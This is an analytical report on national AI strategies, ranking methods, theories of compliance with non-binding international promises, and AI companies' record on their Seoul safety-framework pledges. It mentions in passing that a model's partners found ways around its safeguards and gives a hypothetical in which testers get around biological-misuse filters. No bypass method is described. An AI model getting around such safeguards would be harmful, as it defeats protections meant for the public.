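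In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government set up an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, and gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet meetings, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute, the renamed British safety institute, to the prime minister's department. Four months later, Liz Kendall, who had been technology secretary when the progress report came out, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would win on AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that "this has not been the case so far". Kendall was arguing for more money in the next spending review, but her criticism also covers her own time in office.

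### China

China's main plan dates from July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a strategy for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ritchie and colleagues trace the plan partly to AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that had beaten the world champion at the board game Go.

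China's 2017 plan set targets for the value of its core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030. The country's industry ministry put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, so China passed the final target five years early. This is partly because the planners could not foresee the boom that followed ChatGPT. Officials also have some freedom in deciding which companies count as core. A large industry is not necessarily the most innovative one, so the figure doesn't settle whether China will reach the plan's broader goal for 2030.

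China's AI Plus programme of August 2025 shifted the emphasis to getting companies, public services and consumers to use AI widely. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It didn't specify whether these are percentages of people, firms or machines, which will make it easy to claim that the targets have been met. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme, so ministries and provinces now have to fit it into their own plans.

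Chinese officials tend to report totals of this kind, and no audit like the Wilson Center's exists for the 2017 plan. Some evidence about the results comes from China's competitors. The American government's testing centre has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and assessed the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3, jointly with the British institute. The two governments probably would not test these models if they were far behind.

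### The European Union

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, aiming to make Europe a global leader in AI. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU already had a target for 75% of companies to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030.

Much of the plan depends on "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers train models. Larger "gigafactories" are to follow. The plan had counted on 13 AI factories, and the EU had selected 19 by October 2025, though a selected site may not have its supercomputer yet. AI adoption among companies is rising quickly from a low base. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

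In 2024, the European Court of Auditors found that the investment targets in the Commission's earlier AI plans were vague and out of date, and thought the Commission and national governments coordinated poorly. The 2025 plan has better investment targets, but 27 national governments still control power lines, planning permission and most public money, so the coordination problem probably remains.

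### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. Its official slogan is "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The main numerical target was at least 10,000 graphics processors for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. By the time of the New Delhi summit, the scheme had 38,000.

India reached 38,000 chips cheaply because the government mostly doesn't buy them. Private data centre companies offer them at agreed prices, and the government pays part of the user's bill. The figure therefore counts the chips companies have made available, whether or not Indian researchers are using them.

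The 20,000 extra processors that the government announced at the summit are part of a planned second phase. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the event, reports that they would double the country's AI compute within six months. The number of processors would rise by about half, from 38,000 to 58,000, so compute would double only if the new chips are much faster than the old ones. Indian companies also presented their own language models at the summit, including one from Sarvam AI that handles 22 Indian languages.

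India joined Pax Silica during the summit, but it also has mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia outside the group. The Asia Group reads this as hedging, which makes sense for a country that wants American chips without depending on America for everything.

### Middle-sized powers

Countries with smaller budgets tend to build on something they already have. South Korea wants to become one of the top three AI powers, and its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Its government chose five teams in 2025 to develop Korean models and planned to drop the weaker teams at each round of evaluation.

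Japan has strong robotics companies and an ageing workforce, so its government has funded AI that controls machines. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and in 2025 Japan passed a light-touch law with no penalties for companies. Canada launched one of the first national AI strategies in 2017 and built it around research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. It later added up to C$2 billion for compute, after years in which companies elsewhere often made money from Canadian research.

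The United Arab Emirates has capital and cheap energy, and plans a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It is also becoming an exporter. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, agreed at the New Delhi summit to help build a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. The strategy depends on American chips, so Washington can slow it down by withholding licences.

### How country rankings work

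Governments often cite rankings as evidence that a strategy is working. Two of the best known are Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company. Researchers choose indicators, such as research papers, private investment or the number of supercomputers. They convert each one to a common scale, usually 0 to 100, multiply it by a weight that reflects how important they think it is, and add up the results. Stanford's 2024 edition used 42 indicators for 36 countries, and Tortoise's used 122 for 83.

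Both rankings put the United States first and China second that year, but they differed further down. Singapore came third in Tortoise's index and tenth in Stanford's. India came tenth in Tortoise's and fourth in Stanford's. A likely reason is that Tortoise gives credit for intensity, meaning AI activity relative to a country's size, which favours small rich countries.

The weights matter as much as the indicators. Take three imaginary countries with scores for research, investment and adoption.

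| | Research | Investment | Adoption | Equal weights | Research counts for half | Adoption counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60.0 | **67.5** | 52.5 |
| Country B | 70 | 70 | 55 | **65.0** | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Country C | 50 | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 60.0 | **67.5** |

In each of the last two columns, one indicator counts for half and the other two count for a quarter each. With research at half, Country A's score is 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 30, or 67.5. Each country comes first under one set of weights, though only the weights have changed. Stanford lets users set their own weights on its website, so anyone can try this with real data.

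Changes in score are also hard to interpret because each country is scored relative to the leader. If the leading country gets 100 for investment and another invests half as much, the second gets about 50. If the leader then doubles its investment, the second country drops to about 25 without having cut anything. A country's score can therefore fall because its government's strategy failed, or only because American companies invested much more.

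### How much of the strategies concerns safety

Safety is a small part of all these strategies, though how small depends on what counts as safety. By a rough count, four of the thirty headings in the American plan are mainly about severe risks or testing models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, highlights planned investment in interpretability and control, which means understanding how models work inside and keeping them predictable. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed this investment and the plan's attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

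The administration has carried out some of the plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI safety institute, has published several model evaluations, which the Wilson Center counts among the strongest evidence that the administration has delivered on national security. The auditors found much less progress on biosecurity. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order could unknowingly help someone build a pathogen, so the plan called for enforceable customer screening and a way for companies to warn one another about suspicious customers, but the auditors found neither.

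The administration has also acted outside the plan. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The following month, MLex judged that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered from that policy document" and unsettled the market. Although its strategy was about winning a race, the government was willing to interfere with an American company's product once the danger seemed concrete.

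Britain spends more on safety than its plan would suggest. DSIT's progress report covers safety under one of its seven subject headings, together with regulation and assurance, and much of that section is about helping companies bring products to market. But the government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million in its 2025 spending review. The package announced in October 2026 in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million, along with £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. For comparison, the same package included another £60 million for investment in British AI companies, and the government has committed £2 billion to compute.

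India's AI mission allots about 20 crore of its 10,372 crore rupee budget, or 0.2%, to a pillar called Safe and Trusted AI, compared with 44% for compute. China's 2017 plan called for the ability to assess and control AI safety by 2025, but it gave no measure of success for this goal, though it set targets for industry. The EU put most of its safety rules into a separate law, so its AI Continent plan deals mainly with helping companies comply.

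Governments that funded safety mostly paid for testing and research. This work has moved faster than the data centres, partly because a testing institute can publish an evaluation without waiting for a grid connection. Testing and research also rarely force anyone to give up a commercial advantage. The Wilson Center could not find out from public records whether American agencies use the evaluations when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure.

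## Why states keep or break non-binding promises

Thirty years before the Bletchley summit, lawyers and political scientists were already arguing about why governments keep international promises. Most accept that governments keep a large share of their promises. They disagree about how much this proves, since a government can keep every promise by promising only what it was going to do anyway.

### Why states might comply without being forced

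In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to do what they have agreed to do. They admit this is an assumption, because nobody can count all the occasions on which states obeyed or broke a treaty. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it isn't clear how to score its compliance.

States keep treaties mostly because of how governments work. Officials are short of time, so once a treaty sets a rule, they usually follow it instead of weighing the costs and benefits again. They also have to persuade colleagues if they want to break the rule, but not if they want to follow it. A state can also refuse to sign a treaty that goes against its interests. By the time it signs, a dozen departments may have argued over the text and got some of what they wanted.

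When states fail to comply, Chayes and Chayes look first for innocent explanations. The text may be ambiguous. For instance, international trade rules banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration got Japanese steel companies to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue about whether this broke the rules. A government may also lack the means to comply. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to report their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years later, only about half had fully done so, and most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help. Finally, a government may need more time to comply.

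If states break promises because the terms are unclear or they lack the capacity to comply, clearer texts and technical help will do more good than punishment. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can survive a fair number of breaches. They compare this to speeding on American interstate highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police mostly let them.

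This reasoning only partly applies to the AI summits. Governments negotiated the declarations in months, so fewer officials have a stake in them than in a treaty that took years, and no one has a legal duty to follow them. But Chayes and Chayes think non-binding texts can matter too. They cite the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights promises by the communist governments of Eastern Europe. They think the authority of human rights agreements, including this one, helped bring on the revolutions of the 1980s.

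Few of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have the engineers or compute to test frontier models, which would explain why most of them don't. But lack of capacity doesn't explain why the Seoul ministers never reported publicly on their plan for severe-risk thresholds, since Britain and the United States both had testing institutes by then.

### The objection about shallow promises

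Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She goes to thirty concerts, half in her own district and half in one that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. The orchestras do equally well, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. She can learn very little from the number of mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

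States also choose which agreements to make. They rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break, so most existing agreements are ones that states find easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore want to measure an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In one model of the problem, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper, so deeper cuts need heavier penalties. For a cut of 5%, the threat of losing the agreement for two periods is enough to make both countries comply. No threat, even to end the agreement for good, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

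The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues offer is mixed but fairly strong. A 1972 American-Soviet agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction. A later agreement would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Both governments could keep such promises while carrying on much as planned. Downs and colleagues also cite research on the Montreal Protocol which found that polluters were already willing to make the cuts it required. That is a good reason to doubt that the protocol caused the first round of cuts, though it probably applies less to the complete phase-out that governments agreed to in 1990.

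Oil tankers are a better test, because governments tried to solve the same problem twice. From 1954 to 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limit many times over. Then they required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain any ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The threat of detention surely helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because inspectors can also see a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

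Some cases are awkward for Downs and colleagues too. The American-Soviet treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic weapons made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts look deep only in comparison with a Soviet system that was disappearing. That explanation is less convincing for the missile treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

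### When soft law is the better choice

Both of these accounts are mainly about treaties. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two political scientists, asked why states so often settle for something weaker. *Hard vs. Soft Law*, a law review article from 2010, sets out their scheme, in which an agreement may be soft because its wording is vague, because it imposes no legal duty, or because it gives no outside body the power to interpret and apply it. World trade law is fairly hard in all three respects. The summit declarations impose no legal duty and give no outside body that power, so under this scheme they differ only in how precise they are. When the Seoul ministers set a deadline for their work on thresholds, they made that promise more precise but no more binding.

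According to Abbott and Snidal, hard law suits states when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and would harm the others. Soft law makes more sense when there are many parties, when the facts are uncertain, when the subject is politically sensitive or when it would be hard to get a treaty through national parliaments. Soft law is quicker to negotiate, and governments can revise it as they learn more.

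AI meets the conditions for both soft and hard law. The facts change every few months and about 90 governments and organisations want a say, which favours soft law. But a country could gain a great deal by breaking a promise of restraint, which favours hard law. Abbott and Snidal's scheme explains why governments started with declarations, but it gives less reason to expect the declarations to hold once keeping them requires sacrifices.

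Supporters of soft law also claim, directly against Downs and colleagues, that states will promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. *Hard vs. Soft Law* lists this among soft law's advantages. It may well be true, but states may not deliver what they promise. The tanker owners did not deliver until ports could detain their ships.

### A race between two countries that meet again

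A simple game shows when a promise can hold without a court to enforce it. Suppose two countries each decide, every year, whether to hold back on AI or to race. Holding back might mean delaying a powerful model until testers have finished evaluating it. The table gives one country's payoff for the year, and the other country's payoffs mirror it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
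| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 5 | 1 |

If the countries face this choice only once, both race. Each scores higher by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Now suppose they meet every year with no known end. Each promises to hold back until it learns that the other has raced, and then to race forever. Let *w* be the weight a country puts on next year compared with this year. If *w* is 0.6, a point next year is worth 0.6 of a point today, a point the year after is worth 0.36, and so on.

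A country that always holds back gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A country that breaks its promise gets 5 in the first year. The rival then finds out, both race, and the country gets 1 a year from then on, so its total is 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. Restraint lasts if both countries value next year at least half as much as this one. Replacing the 0 in the table with any other number below 1 would not change this result.

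If the rival needs two years to detect cheating, the cheating country collects 5 twice. Its total is then 5 + 5*w* + *w*²/(1 − *w*), and the same steps give 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*². So *w*² must be at least 0.5, and *w* at least about 0.71. For two countries with a weight of 0.6, holding back is worth 7.5 each, while cheating is worth 6.5 if the rival finds out after one year and 8.9 if it takes two. The slower detection is therefore enough to break the agreement. If detection takes four years, the weight must be at least 0.84.

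A bigger prize has a similar effect. If racing alone has a payoff of 9 instead of 5, the minimum weight with one-year detection rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This is the depth problem again, in which a promise becomes harder to sustain as a country gives up more by holding back.

The game gives some support to both sides of the older argument. Chayes and Chayes want more transparency, and faster detection does make restraint easier. But it works only because the rival responds to cheating. If the rival kept holding back, the cheat would collect 5 every year, however quickly it was detected.

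The model assumes two identical countries that completely control their own AI developers, while real governments deal with private companies that may not tell them much. It also assumes that both countries agree on what counts as racing and that neither wrongly accuses the other. With only two players, retaliation affects only the cheater, but with ninety signatories, a government that responds to one country's cheating by racing also hurts the countries that kept their word. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist whom Downs and colleagues quote, gives this as one reason why retaliation is unlikely. The model also keeps the payoffs the same every year and leaves out the possibility of disaster.

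### A race that happens only once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how a race to build the first very powerful AI could end in disaster. Each of several competing teams has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

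The danger depends partly on how much the teams mind losing to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are two such teams, skill varies between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. The researchers' formula then gives a care level of 0.5, and so a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the risk rises to 80%. With two teams that mind losing only half as much, the risk is zero.

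Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the risk is lowest when neither team knows how skilled either one is. If the two hostile teams both learn this, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that is far ahead can be careful, but a narrow leader has to cut corners to stay in front, and close races are common enough to raise the risk on average.

This is compatible with the repeated game, where information protects restraint, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the repeated game, a country learns whether its rival has kept a promise and can respond the next year. In the one-off race, teams learn how close their rivals are and have no next year in which to respond. An AI safety institute that publishes test results for foreign models supplies both kinds of information, because the results may reveal that a developer skipped a precaution and also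 show everyone how narrow the gap between rivals is.

Which model fits better depends on whether a lead in AI lasts. Developers have kept overtaking one another so far, so a country that holds back this year can usually catch up later, and the repeated game seems to fit better. If one country could gain a lead that nobody could close, it would have little reason to care about future dealings with the others, and promises of restraint would be weakest when they were most needed.

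### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

The G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, have made non-binding promises at summits for decades. Two research teams at the University of Toronto, one for each group, check whether members keep these promises. Analysts pick a few promises from each summit and look for relevant actions by each member over the following year. They score each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none.

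The percentage is the average score plus 1, divided by 2, so an average of +0.90 becomes 1.90/2, or 95%. This makes the percentages look better than a reader might expect. A score of 0 converts to 50%, whether it describes a member that does half of what it promised or a group in which half the members comply fully and the other half do nothing.

In September 2023, two months before Bletchley, G20 leaders at the New Delhi summit promised to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) scored compliance up to May 2024, and *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) extended the period to October.

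| Member | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Mexico | 0 | +1 |
| Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | +1 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.90 (95%) | +1.00 (100%) |

The final report covers this one promise thoroughly, in about 85 pages, but members needed to do very little for full marks. They had to take some action to promote cooperation and some action to further discussion of international rules. Under the scoring guidelines, an action did not have to be new and could be as slight as "verbal reference affirmation", which seems to mean repeating the promise aloud.

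### Whether full marks answer the objection

Argentina's record shows the limits of what the scores measure. The interim report credits it with "strong action" on cooperation for agreeing to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024. But the General Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, so every other G20 country could claim the same credit, and it would have been hard for any of them to score −1 after that.

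The analysts also list a seminar on web accessibility and AI that Argentina helped to organise on 20 September 2023. The promise is very unlikely to have caused the seminar, which was the third in a series and took place only eleven days after the G20 leaders published their declaration.

Argentina's score rose to +1 in the final report. The analysts added that it had joined a group of countries backing voluntary AI principles and had taken part in adopting a European treaty on AI. Both happened in May 2024, before the interim period ended, so at least part of the improvement came from the analysts finding more evidence rather than from Argentina doing more after the first assessment.

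A score of 100% doesn't refute Downs and colleagues' argument, and is close to what they would predict, because the G20 leaders made a promise that was very easy to keep and every member kept it. To measure the promise's depth, the analysts would need to estimate what each member would have done without it. They could get a rough estimate by scoring ten countries outside the G20 under the same rules. If those countries also scored near 100%, the promise probably changed very little. The scores also don't distinguish between members, since Russia, Canada and Saudi Arabia all have the same one.

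Even deep compliance would not prove that a promise had worked. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Governments could similarly carry out every test they had promised and still miss the danger, if they had agreed on the wrong tests.

But the G20 scores don't show that the promise was worthless. Chayes and Chayes would probably say it is too early to judge, because governments often start with an easy promise and add harder ones. In the first ozone agreement, in 1985, governments promised little more than cooperation and research. Two years later they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 to phase them out. On this view, what matters is whether governments promise more each time. They did at the first AI summits, but they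 made fewer checkable promises after Seoul and none in New Delhi.

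## How companies kept their summit pledges

Governments made most of their summit promises as a group and without deadlines. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments did so individually and accepted a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, so their record is easier to check. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published the safety policy they promised. But a published policy can be weak, or the company can ignore it. Researchers have studied fairly closely whether companies published policies and how good those policies are, but they know much less about whether companies follow them.

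### What the companies promised at Seoul

The main promise was to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The pledge's eight numbered paragraphs set out what companies should do, and AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes them in full.

The companies promised to assess the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, give examples, and explain how they would choose safeguards to keep the risk below those thresholds. They would also explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold. A company could then continue only if it judged the remaining risk low enough. "In the extreme", the companies promised not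 to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that its model must never help a biology student make a dangerous virus. Shortly before release, its testers find that the model can guide someone through most of the steps. The company adds filters that block such requests and tightens security around the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. The company can release the model if the filters withstand attack, but it has promised not to if testers keep getting around them and nobody can fix the problem.

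The other paragraphs deal mainly with accountability. Companies have to assign staff and resources to this work, and tell the public how they are carrying it out unless that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They also have to explain what part, if any, outsiders play. The companies separately affirm current good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and reporting what each model can and can't do.

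In its announcement, the UK government emphasised that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined the promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. That promise is the strongest part of the pledge, but each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain their reasons publicly. That makes it hard to say when a company that loosens its policy has broken the pledge.

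### Who published a framework

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that records which signatories have published safety policies. The table shows their status as of December 2025.

| | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
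| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing rules for AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The later signatories had less time to prepare. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, added new organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

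METR's list already had the same 12 companies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, although xAI's framework was then only a draft. None of the six missing companies was added in the following nine months. Two of the six, Mistral (the leading French developer) and Zhipu (a Chinese company now called Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a set of grades from an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

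Three of the 12 frameworks came out before the Seoul summit, so it doesn't deserve credit for all of them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the timing is good evidence that they published then because of the deadline.

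The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, judged the companies more harshly soon after the deadline. It found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the pledge. It faulted both Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which hadn't, because it checked each component, while METR's list records only whether a suitable document exists.

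Some of the companies without a framework have a reasonable excuse. The pledge covers only frontier models, so a company that no longer builds them has little to write about. Inflection, for example, had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. That excuse doesn't apply to Mistral or Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute still includes among nine leading developers.

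Mistral objected to the institute's whole approach, arguing in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral said its customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair point about who is best placed to add safeguards after release, but the Seoul pledge does not exempt open-weight models. Developers also have more reason to set thresholds before releasing these models, because they can't recall them afterwards. Meta published a framework even though it had released open-weight models for years.

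### The Chinese signatories

Three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese: Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. No Chinese signatory had published one by December 2025. Chinese companies have also made separate domestic safety commitments, and an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discusses how closely these resemble the Seoul pledge.

Chinese developers also work under different rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that China requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and has voluntary technical standards for managing AI risks. This gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western firms on some indicators. A company that answers to a regulator may see less need to publish its own document.

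Z.ai has done some of the work that a framework would describe. Unlike Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and reviewers credited it with safety research built into its products. They were much less impressed by its reliance on government guidance for extreme risks, which the institute described as "complete passivity". Z.ai has not published a threshold for holding back a model, so nobody outside the company can tell when it would do so.

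### How good the published frameworks are

The most detailed review of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all 12 against 65 weighted criteria. It gives reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

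Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

As a hypothetical example of how this composite works, Company A scores 80% for identifying risks and 10% for auditing, an average of 45% if the two criteria are weighted equally. Company B scores 20% and 60%, an average of 40%. A company that matched A on identifying risks and B on auditing would score 70% using only existing practices. The real composite is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

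Companies could improve most on governance, where the composite scores 75% and the median company 20%. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the composite scores only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may still be under development. If so, it is easier to excuse a company for setting a vague threshold than for putting no one in charge of checking it.

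Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that nobody could measure. The companies agreed in the Seoul pledge that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so on this point their frameworks fall short of their own commitments as well as of standards borrowed from nuclear power.

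The researchers scored Anthropic at 34% against SaferAI's standard, which is much more demanding than the Seoul pledge, so the score doesn't mean that the company kept a third of its promises. They checked whether a commitment was present in the text, without assessing how good it was or whether the company acted on it. The scoring also involved subjective judgement, and the researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

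A careful developer could therefore score lower than a careless one whose policy was longer. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, attributed Google's low score in an earlier round to a shortage of firm commitments in its policies, even though the company did some good safety research.

### The newest company grades

The Future of Life Institute covers a wider range of conduct in its July 2026 index. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided how to weight the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

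The table combines the results with the previous scores from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition.

| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Has a framework | Grade for framework | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
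| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

Signing the pledge is a poor guide to a company's grade. Mistral signed and came last, below two Chinese companies that never signed. Having a framework is a better guide, because the top four companies all have one. But xAI also has one and scored lower overall than Z.ai. Reviewers found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its model release decisions, so crossing a threshold would have no definite consequence.

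Among the eight companies in both editions, the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because of xAI and DeepSeek. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents and appointed one new reviewer. Small changes among the top-scoring companies mean little, such as OpenAI's loss of 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the institute's table, though the accompanying text still gives C+.

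The grades also depend on the graders' views. Axios noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel of industry engineers would probably have given higher grades but might well have ranked the companies in a similar order, because a reviewer's level of worry has little effect on judging such things as whether a company has a framework or uses outside testers.

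The institute also admits that it can't verify what companies report about themselves. This is a serious weakness in the parts of its safety index that go beyond published policy. For example, the institute credits OpenAI with the broadest risk assessment, but OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but they didn't define whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment.

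### Whether companies do what they promised

The best attempt to measure companies' conduct covers an earlier pledge. In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments covered testing, security and openness with the public, much like the good practices listed in the Seoul pledge.

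Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 indicators based on their exact wording. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers used evidence published up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the information that determined its score.

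The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. These companies also have larger safety teams and more to lose from a bad reputation, so membership itself may not have raised their scores.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of these, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

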